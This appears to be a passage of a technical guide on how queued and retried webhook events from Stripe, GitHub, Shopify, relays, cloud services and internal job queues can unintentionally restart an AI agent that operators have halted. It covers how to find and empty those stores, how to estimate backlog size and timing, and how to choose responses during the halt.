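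The event for a needed action leaves out the details, so the code has to fetch the session to see what it still needs. This helps prevent the code from performing the same action twice. But if the agent asked for a refund on Friday and the session is still waiting on Sunday, the refund will still be listed as needed. OpenAI does set a time limit for one kind of request. When a session needs to connect to a computing environment on the company's own machines, OpenAI waits up to five minutes and then fails the submission.

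### Why a duplicate can do more harm with an agent

Fixed code that receives the same dispute twice normally takes the same steps and arrives at the same amount. Its developer can attach a key based on the event's ID to the refund request, and a payment processor that supports such keys will then pay only once. An agent may decide differently the second time, for example by refunding the customer on Saturday and contesting the same dispute on Sunday, or by offering two different partial refunds. If the agent's software creates a new key for every action, the processor cannot recognise the second refund as a repeat. Emails and comments often have no protection against duplicates.

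The agent may also see what it did the first time. If it reads the order history, it may notice the refund and stop, but it could also mistake the refund for an error and ask the customer to return the money.

Checking event IDs does not catch every duplicate. Stripe sometimes creates two events with different IDs for the same change. It advises developers to identify these by the event's type and the object's ID. OpenAI rarely sends duplicates, and developers can identify them by the ID in the request's header.

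### Evidence from real outages

There seems to be no published case of a webhook backlog restarting an AI agent that a company had deliberately halted. This is only weak evidence that such restarts are rare, because they can look like normal recoveries and a company that noticed one would have little reason to publicise it. The closest documented cases are ordinary outages.

On 13 March 2026, a background service at 1099Policy, which arranges insurance for independent contractors, lost its connection to another internal system and did not recover. According to 1099Policy's *Delayed Webhooks and Notifications* (2026), undelivered events queued up from about 09:14 to 16:35 UTC. Staff then restarted the service, and it processed all the queued events. The notice doesn't mention anyone choosing which events to release. This was the right result for an outage, and 1099Policy reported losing no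 events. The company planned to add automatic recovery, which could release a similar backlog without anyone restarting the service.

This backlog built up on the sender's side, so events could have reached a customer's receiver seven hours late even if the receiver was working perfectly. 1099Policy's *Webhook Event Deliveries Disrupted* (2026) describes a longer disruption at the company that same week. After moving its infrastructure, the company recorded events between 8 and 12 March but did not deliver them until it replayed them later. Some could have arrived about four days late, which is longer than the retry windows of Stripe and OpenAI.

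Other services recover similarly. After a webhook fault, Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, told customers that queued events would "backfill automatically" and that they might see more webhook activity than usual. In *Webhook Recovery After Outage*, Shota_Yamamoto asked what happens after a Shopify outage. A developer whose app handles millions of webhooks a day described a sharp drop in traffic followed by a surge of delayed messages.

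*Delayed Real-time Events and Apparent Data Loss when Re-enabling Event Streams Webhook*, a report by a user of the login service Auth0, describes something closer to a deliberate halt. Whenever the user turned a disabled webhook back on, Auth0 immediately sent many events that seemed to date from when it was off. New events did not appear until the old ones had gone through, which took perhaps one or two hours. The user suspected that Auth0 had stored events while the webhook was disabled. If so, disabling an endpoint at Auth0 only postpones the work, whereas at Stripe it can end an event's retries.

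## Finding the other places where old events wait

An operator who checks only Stripe's list of pending deliveries can miss most of the backlog. An event that Stripe shows as delivered may still be waiting in a relay, a cloud service, a queue on the company's server or a dead-letter queue. Some companies also run jobs that fetch old events or request them again. Any of these can send old events to the refund agent after Stripe's retries have ended.

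The shop can find these stores by tracing the events from both ends:

1. List every endpoint registered with the provider, including old and test ones, and find out who runs the program at each address. Stripe sends a separate copy of an event to each endpoint that subscribes to it.
2. Follow the event from each address to the next program until it reaches the agent, and write down every place that stores it on the way.
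3. Start again from the agent. List every queue it reads and every program that can write to those queues.
4. List every script, scheduled job and start-up job that can fetch events from the provider or request redelivery. The provider's list of API keys is a good place to look for jobs that everyone has forgotten.

For each store, the operator needs to know what it holds and for how long, what makes it resume delivery, and how to pause and empty it.

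### Pausing usually keeps the backlog

Many of these services have a pause button, but it normally stops only the deliveries and leaves the stored events in place. Cloudflare's *Pause and Purge* explains that a paused queue continues to receive and store messages. They disappear only if they pass the queue's retention period. The data-transfer service Fivetran likewise keeps events that arrive from Snowplow, an analytics tool, while a connection is paused, and processes all of them when someone resumes it.

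Some services don't save events for later. According to Nylas' *Pausing webhooks and webhook retries?*, the email and calendar service does not queue events that occur while a webhook is paused, so it does not deliver them afterwards. The operator has to look up what "pause" means for each service.

Only purging or expiry removes a backlog, and a purge may be incomplete, so the operator should count what is left after any purge. Upstash's *Bulk Cancel Messages* warns that it may be too late to cancel a message already on its way to the receiver, and that some messages may remain at the end of a bulk cancellation. A request with no filter cancels every message in the account, including any for systems that nobody meant to halt.

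If the shop empties its internal queue while a relay is still forwarding events, the queue fills up again. The shop should therefore first pause whatever feeds the queue, then stop the workers, and purge the queue last, after someone has decided which events to keep.

### Webhook relays

A relay is a service that receives webhooks for a company, stores them and forwards them to the company's own receiver. If the shop used the relay Hookdeck, Hookdeck would send Stripe a 2xx response within seconds. Stripe would then have nothing to retry, and the backlog would build up at Hookdeck instead.

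Hookdeck's *Pause and Resume Connections* describes how to pause the connection between a source, such as Stripe, and a destination, such as the shop's receiver. During the pause, Hookdeck still accepts events and shows how many are queued. When someone clicks "Unpause", it starts delivering them, subject to any rate limit the shop has set. Hookdeck recommends pausing for maintenance, and one of its sample scripts pauses a connection, waits for the work to finish and unpauses it automatically. A script like that would be dangerous during a halt because it would release the backlog without anyone's approval.

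If the operator switches off the receiver without pausing the connection, Hookdeck follows the connection's retry rule. Hookdeck's *Retries* gives a limit of 50 automatic retries per event. For payments, Hookdeck suggests five retries, with waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. It says this covers about 24 hours, but the waits add up to 31 hours if each begins when the previous attempt fails.

To empty the queue, the operator cancels events one at a time or in bulk. According to Hookdeck's *Cancellations*, bulk cancellation covers only events that match the event list's current filters and time range. If the list shows only the last 24 hours, older events, such as Friday evening's, stay in the queue.

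Cancelled events also stay in Hookdeck's history, where a person can still retry them until the retention period ends. An event that Hookdeck had never tried to deliver gets the status "Cancelled", but one that had already failed goes back to "Failed". A colleague who later selects all failed events and clicks "Bulk Retry" would therefore probably send some of the cancelled ones to the agent. Hookdeck's *Event Gateway Pricing* lists retention periods of 3, 7 or 30 days for the standard plans, all longer than the shop's weekend halt.

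Svix's customers are mostly the companies that send webhooks, so a company may receive events through Svix without having an account there. Svix's *Retry Schedule* lists eight attempts over about 27 and a half hours. The last attempt for an event from 18:00 on Friday would be at about 21:35 on Saturday, but the event could still be resent from the portal that Svix offers to receiving companies. There, "Recover Failed" resends every failed message since a chosen date. "Replay Missing" sends messages that Svix has never tried to deliver to that endpoint, which could include those from when the endpoint was disabled. Svix's *Payload Retention* gives a retention period of 90 days for message contents unless the sender chooses a different one, so either button could restart work from a halt two months earlier.

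Some providers that send their own webhooks have similar buttons. FileForms, which handles company filings, has one that requeues every undelivered event for an endpoint, including events whose automatic retries had run out (*Retries & Redelivery*). It then sends them in its next sweep, which runs every five minutes. Akamai offers redelivery of failed events for seven days, then deletes them (*Undelivered events*).

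### Cloud event services

Cloud companies sell services that pass events between programs. Stripe and Shopify can deliver to Amazon EventBridge instead of to a web address, and Shopify can also deliver to Google Pub/Sub. The cloud service's limits then determine how long an event can wait.

| Service | Default | Maximum | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SNS, sending to a web address | 3 retries, about 20 seconds apart | 1 hour of retries | Discards the message unless there is a dead-letter queue |
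| Amazon SNS, sending to Amazon's Lambda or SQS | 100,015 attempts over 23 days | The same; customers cannot change it | Discards the message unless there is a dead-letter queue |
| Amazon EventBridge | 24 hours or 185 retries | The same | Drops the event unless there is a dead-letter queue |
| Azure Event Grid | 24 hours or 30 attempts | The same | Drops the event unless dead-lettering is on |
| Google Pub/Sub | Keeps messages for 7 days | 31 days | May discard the message |

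Amazon SNS sends a copy of each message to all of its subscribers. AWS's *Amazon SNS message delivery retries* describes retries that last 23 days when one of Amazon's own services cannot accept a message. If SNS feeds an SQS queue and the operator stops the worker that reads the queue, SNS has already delivered the message, so SQS's retention period applies instead. For a web address, the default retries end after about a minute. A receiver that was off all weekend would miss nearly everything sent to it, and none of those messages would come back when it restarted unless someone had attached a dead-letter queue.

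EventBridge routes events to targets according to rules. AWS's *How EventBridge retries delivering events* gives the default retry limits, and AWS's *How do I troubleshoot issues with EventBridge rules?* says they are also the maximum. The same limits apply to EventBridge Scheduler, which starts jobs at set times, according to AWS's *RetryPolicy*. A scheduled job that failed on Saturday evening could therefore still run on Sunday afternoon. Disabling a rule stops it from matching new events but may not cancel retries already under way. EventBridge can also archive past events, by default indefinitely, and anyone with the right permissions can replay them. Neither SNS nor EventBridge has a purge command for pending retries, so the operator has to wait for them to expire.

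Azure Event Grid has no command to purge undelivered events. With dead-lettering on, it writes them as files to a storage account, where they stay until a person or a clean-up rule deletes them. Event Grid does not resend these events by itself, but a company may have a script that does.

Pub/Sub holds the largest backlog of the four by default. Google Cloud's *Subscription properties* gives the retention periods for a subscription, the queue of messages for one receiving program. An operator can pause push delivery by removing the push settings, but Google Cloud confirms that messages continue to accumulate. By default, Pub/Sub deletes a subscription after 31 days without activity, so a halt that long could remove the subscription as well as the messages.

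To empty a Pub/Sub subscription, the operator uses seek, which marks messages as acknowledged or unacknowledged in bulk. Google Cloud's *Replay and purge messages with seek* explains that seeking to a time in the future purges all messages. The purge may take a minute to take full effect, so a worker that starts immediately after the seek can still receive old messages. The chosen time should be only slightly in the future, because Pub/Sub seems to also treat any message that arrives before then as acknowledged.

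The same function can undo a purge. If the subscription keeps acknowledged messages, seeking to Friday evening makes them all available again. Seeking to a snapshot, a saved record of which messages were unacknowledged at a given moment, does the same. A snapshot lasts up to seven days. Google suggests taking one before deploying new code, so a developer who fixes the agent during the halt may well have taken one. The operator should delete any snapshots along with the backlog, and check whether the topic, the channel senders publish to, has its own retention. It is off by default, but an owner can set it to as much as 31 days.

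### Queues the company runs itself

The internal queue is the store most likely to restart an agent, since the worker can read it without any new delivery from the provider. How to pause and empty it depends on the software:

| System | How long events wait | How to pause it | How to empty it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SQS | 4 days by default, 14 at most | Stop every program that reads the queue | The purge command, which takes up to a minute |
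| RabbitMQ | No limit unless the owner sets one | Stop the workers | `rabbitmqctl purge_queue` |
| Kafka | 7 days by default; the owner can choose any period | Stop the workers | Move the workers' bookmark to the end with `kafka-consumer-groups` |
| Celery | As long as the message system underneath keeps them | Stop the workers | `celery purge` |
| Sidekiq | No limit for waiting jobs; about three weeks of retries for failed ones | Stop the workers | Clear the queues, the retry set and the scheduled set separately |

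An event the agent was handling when it was halted may come back even if the operator purges the queue. SQS hides a message for 30 seconds by default while a worker handles it, then shows it again if the worker has not deleted it. RabbitMQ's purge skips messages that a worker has taken but not acknowledged, and RabbitMQ returns them to the queue when that worker disconnects. Celery workers also reserve tasks in advance, including tasks scheduled for later. With RabbitMQ and Celery, the operator should therefore stop every worker before purging. The returned event may concern a refund the agent had already paid, so someone should check it by hand.

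Kafka, a system for storing and sharing streams of events, does not remove an event when a worker reads it. Each group of workers has an offset that records how far it has read. Moving the offset to the end skips the backlog for that group, but another group can still read those events. If a group has no active workers for seven days, Kafka by default deletes its offset. The worker's settings then determine where it starts reading. The default is to read only new events, but many developers choose "earliest", which would send the agent everything that Kafka still holds, including events it handled before the halt.

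Sidekiq, which runs background jobs for Ruby programs, keeps failed jobs apart from waiting ones. By default it retries a failed job 25 times, with growing waits between attempts. If the shop halted the agent by revoking its refund key, each refund job would fail and move to the retry set, and clearing the main queue would not remove it. If the shop then issued a new key on Sunday, those jobs would succeed as their retries came due over the following days.

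### Dead-letter queues

Most systems have a command that sends the contents of a dead-letter queue back for processing. In SQS, the command is `StartMessageMoveTask`, which the web console offers as "Start DLQ redrive". By default, it returns the messages to the queue they came from, where the worker reads them like new ones. SQS also gives each returned message a new arrival time, so its retention period starts again. RabbitMQ users can move messages between queues with the Shovel plugin. Sidekiq keeps jobs that have used up their retries in a "dead set", and a person can retry them from Sidekiq's web page. Jobs stay in the set for up to six months, or until it holds 10,000 jobs.

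Events can reach a dead-letter queue early in a halt. Pub/Sub normally retries without a long wait, and it moves a message to a dead-letter topic after five delivery attempts if the owner has set one up and kept the default limit. The main subscription could look almost empty on Saturday morning while the dead-letter topic held most of the backlog.

Many companies set an alarm for when a dead-letter queue starts to fill, and staff usually respond by fixing the fault and sending the messages back. A colleague who does this during a halt would restart the agent's work. The operator should remove the permission to return messages, or at least add a note about the halt to the alarm's instructions. An SQS dead-letter queue is an ordinary queue, so the same purge command empties it.

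### GitHub's redelivery script

GitHub doesn't retry failed deliveries automatically, but it publishes a script that does. GitHub's *About automatically redelivering failed deliveries* gives the full code for a GitHub App, along with a schedule that runs it every six hours on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running programs on its own machines. GitHub also has a version for a single repository's webhook. On each run, the script does the following:

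1. It reads the time of its last run from a variable stored in the repository. If there is none, it goes back 24 hours.
2. It lists all webhook deliveries since that time.
3. It groups them by an identifier that stays the same each time GitHub sends the same event.
4. If no delivery in a group has the status "OK", it asks GitHub to send that event again.
5. It saves the time at which this run began.

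Suppose the operator of the coding agent in the earlier example has installed the GitHub App version, and the agent's server shuts down at 18:00 on Friday. The script keeps running because it is on GitHub's machines. It is scheduled to run eight times before 18:00 on Sunday, from 18:40 on Friday to 12:40 on Sunday (all times are in UTC, which GitHub Actions uses).

Each failed redelivery becomes a new failed delivery, which the next run finds and requests again, so the list grows through the weekend. If a colleague turned the server on at 11:00 on Saturday, 100 minutes might pass before any old events arrived. At 12:40, the script would request every event missed since Friday evening. This cycle may also keep an event available for longer than GitHub's usual three days, if GitHub counts them from the latest attempt.

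The operator can pause the script by disabling its workflow on the repository's Actions page, but this doesn't update the saved time. If the last run was at 12:40 on Friday and someone disables the workflow at 18:05, the first run after it is enabled again on Sunday goes back to Friday at 12:40 and requests redelivery of everything that has failed since. Deleting the variable that holds the saved time doesn't solve this, because the script then goes back 24 hours. To skip the backlog, the operator has to set the variable to the current time, in milliseconds, before enabling the workflow.

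GitHub notes that a company can also run the script on the server that handles its webhooks. Switching off that server stops both the webhook receiver and the script, but switching it back on restarts both.

Few companies seem to request redelivery. On 14 July 2026, a faulty update caused GitHub to lose about 2.4 million records of webhook deliveries in 20 minutes. GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) reports that about 95% of those deliveries had reached their receivers. Of the rest, only 5,463 belonged to webhooks that had retried any deliveries in the previous 28 days. GitHub's percentages for this group are inconsistent, so the exact share is uncertain, but it was clearly a small minority. An operator still has to check, because a single script is enough to restart an agent. The lost records also meant those deliveries could not be redelivered, so GitHub's list may omit events that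 an agent missed.

### Jobs that fetch missed events

A catch-up job requests past events from the provider's API and passes them to the worker. Some catch-up jobs run when the server starts, and others run on a schedule. The payments company Fintoc publishes a typical procedure for recovering from an outage. The program finds the last event it processed, requests all events from then until the endpoint came back, sorts them from oldest to newest, and passes each one to the code that handles live webhooks.

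Fintoc tells developers that it is safe to request too long a period if their handler is idempotent, because events they have already processed cause no further work. After a halt, though, the danger comes from events they have not processed.

Blocking the endpoint doesn't stop a catch-up job, because the job makes outgoing requests instead of receiving webhooks. The job also leaves the provider's delivery list unchanged. In the Shopify forum thread started by Elia_Germanetto, another developer described a job that runs every 15 to 30 minutes, looks for recently updated objects and compares them with a local log. Such a job could find most of the shop's missed work within half an hour of starting. The same developer suggested monitoring the endpoint so that someone could start a backup receiver before Shopify deleted the subscription. If a company has automated that step, its monitoring system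 may end the halt by itself.

The job fetches events from the provider's history, which the shop cannot empty. The operator can disable the job, but when it runs again it will normally continue from its last saved position, so the operator has to move that position forward to the clearance time or mark the missed events as handled. Restoring the server from an older backup would also restore an older position, and the job would fetch even more old events.

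### A worksheet for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's search turns up three things besides Stripe's retries. The internal queue runs on Sidekiq. A start-up job fetches recent events from Stripe. And a developer once tested Hookdeck, on a plan with seven days' retention, and left a paused connection that still receives a copy of every Stripe event and points at the live receiver. The completed worksheet could look like this:

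| Store | Owner | Retention | What resumes it | How it is emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's automatic retries | Payments manager | 3 days | Any program that answers at the endpoint | Expiry |
| Hookdeck connection | Developer who ran the test | 7 days | Someone clicks "Unpause" or retries events | Remove the endpoint at Stripe, cancel in bulk over the full time range, then wait for expiry |
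| Sidekiq queues and scheduled set | Operator | No limit | Any worker that starts | Stop all workers, then clear each one |
| Sidekiq retry set | Operator | About three weeks of retries | Any worker that starts, once a job's wait is over | Stop all workers, then clear the set |
| Sidekiq dead set | Operator | 6 months or 10,000 jobs | Someone retries a job from the web page | Clear the set |
| Start-up job | Developer who maintains the server | 30 days of events at Stripe | The server starts | Impossible at Stripe; move the job's saved position to the clearance time |

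The owner should be a named person who can be reached during the halt and has permission to empty the store. The shop should repeat the search from time to time, because providers add new stores. Slack, for instance, introduced its Delayed Events setting in February 2026 (*Retry delayed events feature now available*, 2026), so an older worksheet for a Slack agent would omit it.

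## Estimating how many events will return, and when

Once the operator has listed the stores, the next step is to estimate how many events each one holds, because that determines what kind of restart is practical. If each dispute takes five minutes to review, one employee could review 40 old disputes in an afternoon, but 2,880 would take 240 hours.

### Counting the live events

For a provider that retries automatically, a first estimate needs three numbers: the rate r at which events occur per hour, the length of the halt H in hours, and the retry window W in hours. If the rate is steady and every delivery fails during the halt, the number of events that the provider will still retry after the restart is about

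r × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two. Until the halt is as long as the window, nothing expires and the backlog grows by r events an hour. After that, old events expire as fast as new ones occur, so the number stays at r × W. Automatic retries end no later than W hours after the restart, because the youngest of these events occurred just before it.

For the refund agent, the 48-hour halt leaves 60 × 48 = 2,880 live events, and Stripe could retry the last of them until Wednesday at 18:00. If the investigation continued until Tuesday evening, the halt would last 96 hours, leaving 60 × 72 = 4,320 events live and 1,440 expired. With Shopify's four-hour window, either halt would leave only 240 live events.

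The formula also works for a queue or a relay, with the retention period in place of W and the time the store has been filling in place of H. The shop's internal queue has no time limit, so if the operator stops only the worker, a 96-hour halt leaves all 5,760 events in the queue. The forgotten Hookdeck connection was paused long before Friday, so by Sunday evening it holds a full seven days of events, or at least 10,080. About 7,200 of those date from before the halt, and the agent has already handled most of them. Only the log of processed event IDs would stop it from handling them again, and only if the log goes back a week.

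The weakest assumption is that events arrive at a steady rate, since most shops get fewer disputes at 04:00 than at noon. For the weekend halt, the operator can use the average rate from earlier weekends. For the 96-hour halt, only events from Saturday evening onwards are still live on Tuesday, so Friday night's rate doesn't affect the estimate.

Where the provider lists its deliveries, the operator can count them instead, but the list may lag. GitHub's *Webhooks delivery degradation* (2025) reports that on 3 December 2025 many deliveries appeared in the log more than an hour after GitHub had sent them. To reduce the load on its database, GitHub also temporarily turned off delivery history for a few customers with very high volumes. It is worth counting again an hour or two later and comparing the total with an independent figure, such as the number of pull requests opened during the halt.

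### A quiet receiver can still have a backlog

The formula gives the number of events, but their timing depends on the waits between retries, which some providers publish. Resend, an email service for developers, makes its first attempt immediately, then retries after 5 seconds, 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 5 hours, 10 hours and another 10 hours. Each wait starts when the previous attempt fails. Rounded to the minute, the attempts after the 5-second retry come 5 minutes, 35 minutes, 2 h 35 min, 7 h 35 min, 17 h 35 min and 27 h 35 min after the event.

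Suppose a receiver that gets 60 events an hour is off for 8 hours and then accepts everything. All 480 missed events are still live, and each one arrives at its next scheduled attempt. The event's age at the restart determines when that is:

| Age of the event at restart | Events | Next attempt, after the event | Arrival, from the start of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 min | 5 | 5 min | 8 h to 8 h 5 min |
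| 5 min to 35 min | 30 | 35 min | 8 h to 8 h 30 min |
| 35 min to 2 h 35 min | 120 | 2 h 35 min | 8 h to 10 h |
| 2 h 35 min to 7 h 35 min | 300 | 7 h 35 min | 8 h to 13 h |
| 7 h 35 min to 8 h | 25 | 17 h 35 min | 17 h 35 min to 18 h |

An event that occurred ten minutes into the halt, for example, had its sixth attempt at 7 h 45 min, 15 minutes before the receiver came back, and its next attempt is ten hours later. No old events arrive between hour 13 and 17 h 35 min. During that time 25 events would still be waiting, but anyone watching the receiver would see only normal traffic and could reasonably conclude that the backlog was gone.

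If every delivery succeeds after the restart, the last old event arrives within the longest single wait in the retry schedule, which is ten hours at Resend. The operator should watch for at least that long. If some deliveries fail again, retries can continue until the retry window ends.

Stripe doesn't publish its waits, but the earlier assumption of one minute, doubling after each failure, gives a similar pattern for the refund agent. If the shop turned everything back on at 18:00 on Sunday without clearing the backlog, the 2,880 events would arrive like this:

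| Period | Old events arriving |
|---|---|
| Sunday 18:00 to 19:00 | 363 |
| Sunday 19:00 to Monday 11:04 | 1,684 |
| Monday 11:04 to 14:15 | 0 |
| Monday 14:15 to Tuesday 04:08 | 833 |

More than a quarter of the backlog, 833 events, would arrive in the middle of a working day after three quiet hours. This would be their last automatic attempt, because the next wait would take them past Stripe's three-day window. If the receiver were down then, the shop would have to resend or fetch the events itself. Stripe's actual waits may differ, so the operator should rely on the next-attempt times in Stripe's list of deliveries.

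Redelivery on request can add to these numbers. 360Learning's training software follows the same retry schedule as Resend and keeps events for 90 days, according to the company's *Retry logic*. One API request can retry up to three days of failures, or as many as 4,320 events at 60 an hour. Resend also lets users replay messages that were delivered successfully, so more events could return than failed.

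### Backlogs that build up at the provider

The estimate so far assumes the provider makes its first attempt promptly. A fault at the provider can delay that attempt by hours, even if the receiver is working. This matters most for GitHub, where an operator might estimate the automatic backlog as zero because GitHub doesn't retry.

In October 2018, GitHub built up a backlog of more than five million webhook events. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, maintenance work cut a network link for 43 seconds, leaving databases on the East and West Coasts of the United States each with data that the other lacked. GitHub paused webhook delivery at 23:19 UTC to protect that data. It began working through the backlog at about 16:45 the next day, some 17 hours after the pause, and finished at 23:03. It processed an average of more than 200 events a second, over twice the rate at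 which they had accumulated.

GitHub dropped about 200,000 of the events because they had outlived an internal time limit. When staff noticed, they paused processing and raised the limit. An operator could not have used GitHub's public retry rules to predict how many events would be dropped or delivered, because the time limit was internal and GitHub changed it partway through the recovery.

Most provider delays are far smaller. On 11 June 2026, the average delay for GitHub webhooks peaked at about 3.4 minutes. The slowest 1% of deliveries took 62 minutes or more at worst, but GitHub lost no events. Delays like this are fairly common. The average peaked at 8.8 minutes four days later, according to GitHub's *Increased latency with webhooks* (2026), and GitHub (2026) reported delays of up to seven minutes on 25 June.

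Shopify had a longer delay on 28 April 2026. Wilson's *The Recovery Surge* describes the delay as seen by Hookdeck, a relay company that receives Shopify webhooks for thousands of merchants. For around eight hours from about 11:00 UTC, deliveries that normally took about two seconds were late by minutes, and sometimes by more than an hour. As Shopify recovered, volumes rose to as much as three times normal.

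Shopify confirmed the incident but gave different times. Its status notices, which Pingoru's *Shopify incident* (2026) reproduces, put the problem between 14:46 and 21:20 UTC, with a fix at 20:33. In the forum thread *Orders/paid webhooks delayed by 20+ minutes* (2026), Shopify staff said it should be fixed as of about 18:00 Eastern time (22:00 UTC). Wilson's earlier start is probably right, because a developer in the same thread posted an event that occurred at 12:43 UTC and arrived at 13:33, over an hour before Shopify's first notice. Only Hookdeck, which sells protection against such surges, reports the threefold surge, and a total across thousands of merchants is a poor guide to the peak at any one of them.

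For a halt, the operator should add the provider's delay to the latest possible arrival time. If the provider is running D hours late and counts its retry window of W hours from the first attempt, old events can arrive until D + W hours after the restart. The operator should also check the provider's status page before assuming that a quiet receiver means the backlog is empty, though the page may be an hour or more behind.

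### How long the agent needs to catch up

Even after every old event has arrived, the agent may take days to get through them. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* gives the time as the backlog divided by spare capacity, which is the rate at which the workers can handle events minus the rate at which new ones arrive. If the refund agent can handle 80 events an hour and 60 new ones arrive each hour, it needs 2,880 ÷ (80 − 60) = 144 hours, or six days, to clear the backlog. If it could handle only 60 an hour, it would keep up with new disputes but never reduce the backlog.

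*Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, makes the same point with an hour-long outage. Clearing that backlog in another hour takes double the usual capacity. By that rule, the shop's agent would need to handle 120 events an hour for 48 hours.

The wait also affects customers whose events arrive after the restart. If all 2,880 events were in one queue at the restart and the agent took them in order, a customer who opened a dispute a minute later would wait 36 hours for the agent to reach it.

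Old events may also take longer to process, for instance because cached data has expired or the agent has to work out what staff did in the meantime. InfoQ suggests multiplying the spare capacity by a measured factor, such as 0.7, which would stretch the six days to almost nine. This assumes that new events still take the normal time, but in a single queue they wait so long that they become old too. If every event slowed the agent down that much, its total capacity would fall from 80 events an hour to 56, and the backlog would grow.

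### How returning events cause more retries

In the Stripe example, the receiver gets 363 old events and 60 new ones in the first hour, about seven times its normal traffic. A receiver that only stores and acknowledges each event should handle this easily. One that first looks up the customer and the order may slow down until some responses miss the provider's time limit. The provider then retries those events, even if the receiver finishes processing them late, and the retries slow the receiver further.

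Under Little's Law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of jobs in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. If the agent spends two minutes on each event, 60 events an hour keep an average of two agent sessions running. At 423 events an hour, a system that immediately starts a session for each event would average about 14. If the sessions share a rate limit at the AI company, each may take longer, which would raise the number further.

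The same thing can happen inside the company's own queue if a worker takes longer to process a message than Amazon SQS keeps it hidden. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, a second worker, and then a third, can process the same message in parallel. Workers tend to slow down under heavy load, so the extra copies add work when the system is already busy. With the default of 30 seconds, an agent that needed two minutes per dispute could have four sessions deciding on the same refund. A developer would probably notice that in normal use and choose a longer time, but a surge could still slow the agent enough to exceed it.

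InfoQ describes an order-processing system in which this kind of feedback outlasted the original fault. A payment service was down for about eight minutes, and some 200,000 messages built up. The programs sending the orders had kept retrying, so messages were arriving at 2.5 times the normal rate when the service recovered. The queue kept growing for another 40 minutes, although every worker was healthy.

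Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock overloads a system and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the shock ends. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but stayed overloaded when the queue had room for 150.

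The larger queue did more harm because requests waited in it longer. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reached a request, the client had given up and sent another. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the client's time limit.

Cutting the load can break the cycle, which is one reason to limit the rate at restart. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server with the same capacity but a normal load of 9.5 requests a second, a nine-second time limit and three retries. Its queue was still full 600 seconds after a spike. When the researchers limited the load to 8 requests a second, the server recovered quickly.

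*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of them going, and engineers recovered from over 55% by shedding load. The cases do not show how common these failures are among all outages, because the researchers searched specifically for them and companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents.

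Webhook retries alone probably cause permanent overload only rarely. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) modeled clients that retried at short, fixed intervals. A large enough surge made the backlog grow without limit. Exponential backoff removed the failure, and so did handling original requests before retries, which avoided the delay that backoff adds. Most webhook providers already use backoff, with waits that soon reach hours, so an overloaded receiver usually gets time to recover between attempts.

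Backoff gives less protection when a provider is releasing its own backlog, as Shopify was in April, because most of those deliveries are first attempts. It also doesn't protect a company's internal queue that returns unfinished messages at a fixed interval. The shop's greater risk of a lasting overload therefore probably comes from its own queue and workers.

GitHub had this kind of trouble in its own systems in August 2026. On 6 August, a routine deployment overloaded GitHub Actions (GitHub, 2026). During the recovery, a bug assigned machines to jobs that GitHub had already revoked. The machines kept retrying those jobs instead of taking valid ones, which created what GitHub called a "self-amplifying backlog". Eleven days later, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), errors in some Copilot services set off a retry loop in client programs, which staff had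 to bring under control before they could safely restore traffic.

GitHub limited the work that incoming webhooks could start while it recovered on 6 August, at one point to about 15% of normal throughput (IncidentHub, *The August 6, 2026 GitHub Actions Outage*, 2026). It could not replay some of the affected events automatically, so users had to trigger them again. An operator who halted a coding agent on GitHub Actions that day could have expected some events to arrive hours late and others not at all, and no formula based on the retry window would have given the right count.

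## Choosing how to answer deliveries during the halt

The estimates so far assume that every delivery fails during the halt, so the backlog stays at the provider. The operator could instead run a program at the endpoint that accepts the events and either stores or discards them, or stop deliveries with a setting that most providers offer. These options differ in where they leave the events and in whether the operator can reverse them.

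| Option | What happens to the event | Can the operator reverse it? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Most providers keep it and retry until the retry window closes | Yes, until then | A halt shorter than the window, if nothing else can answer at the address |
| 5xx error | Usually the same as no answer | Usually, until the window closes | The same, if the provider retries after a 5xx |
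| 4xx error | Stripe retries it; some other providers drop it | Depends on the provider | Forged requests |
| 410 Gone | Some providers disable the endpoint; Stripe retries the event | The operator can re-enable the endpoint, but the event may not return | Retiring an address for good |
| 429 or 503 with a requested delay | Some providers wait at least that long, then retry | Yes, until the window closes | A pause of minutes or hours |
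| Acknowledge and discard | The provider stops retrying, and the company has no copy | Only if the provider can list or resend old events | Events that will be worthless after the halt |
| Acknowledge and put in a hold store | The provider stops retrying, and the company has a copy | Yes | Most halts in which the events still matter |
| Disable the endpoint | The provider sends nothing; at Stripe, retries that fall due also end | The setting, yes; ended retries, no | No hold store is ready, and the provider lists past events |
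| Delete the endpoint | The provider sends nothing more to it | Usually not | Retiring an endpoint for good |

### The same error can save an event or lose it

Webhook senders react differently to a 503, the normal response from a server that is temporarily unavailable. Stripe keeps the event and retries it for up to three days. Zapier, which connects different companies' apps, retries for only about 25 minutes and then drops the event. According to HighLevel's *Automated Webhook Retries*, the marketing software company retries only after a 429 ("too many requests") and treats every other error as final. Method, a financial software company, disables the whole webhook after a 5xx error or an answer that takes longer than five seconds, according to its *Webhook errors* (2025).

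An operator who returned a 503 to all four services from Friday evening would still have the weekend's Stripe events on Sunday, but nearly all of Zapier's and all of HighLevel's would be lost, and the Method webhook would be disabled.

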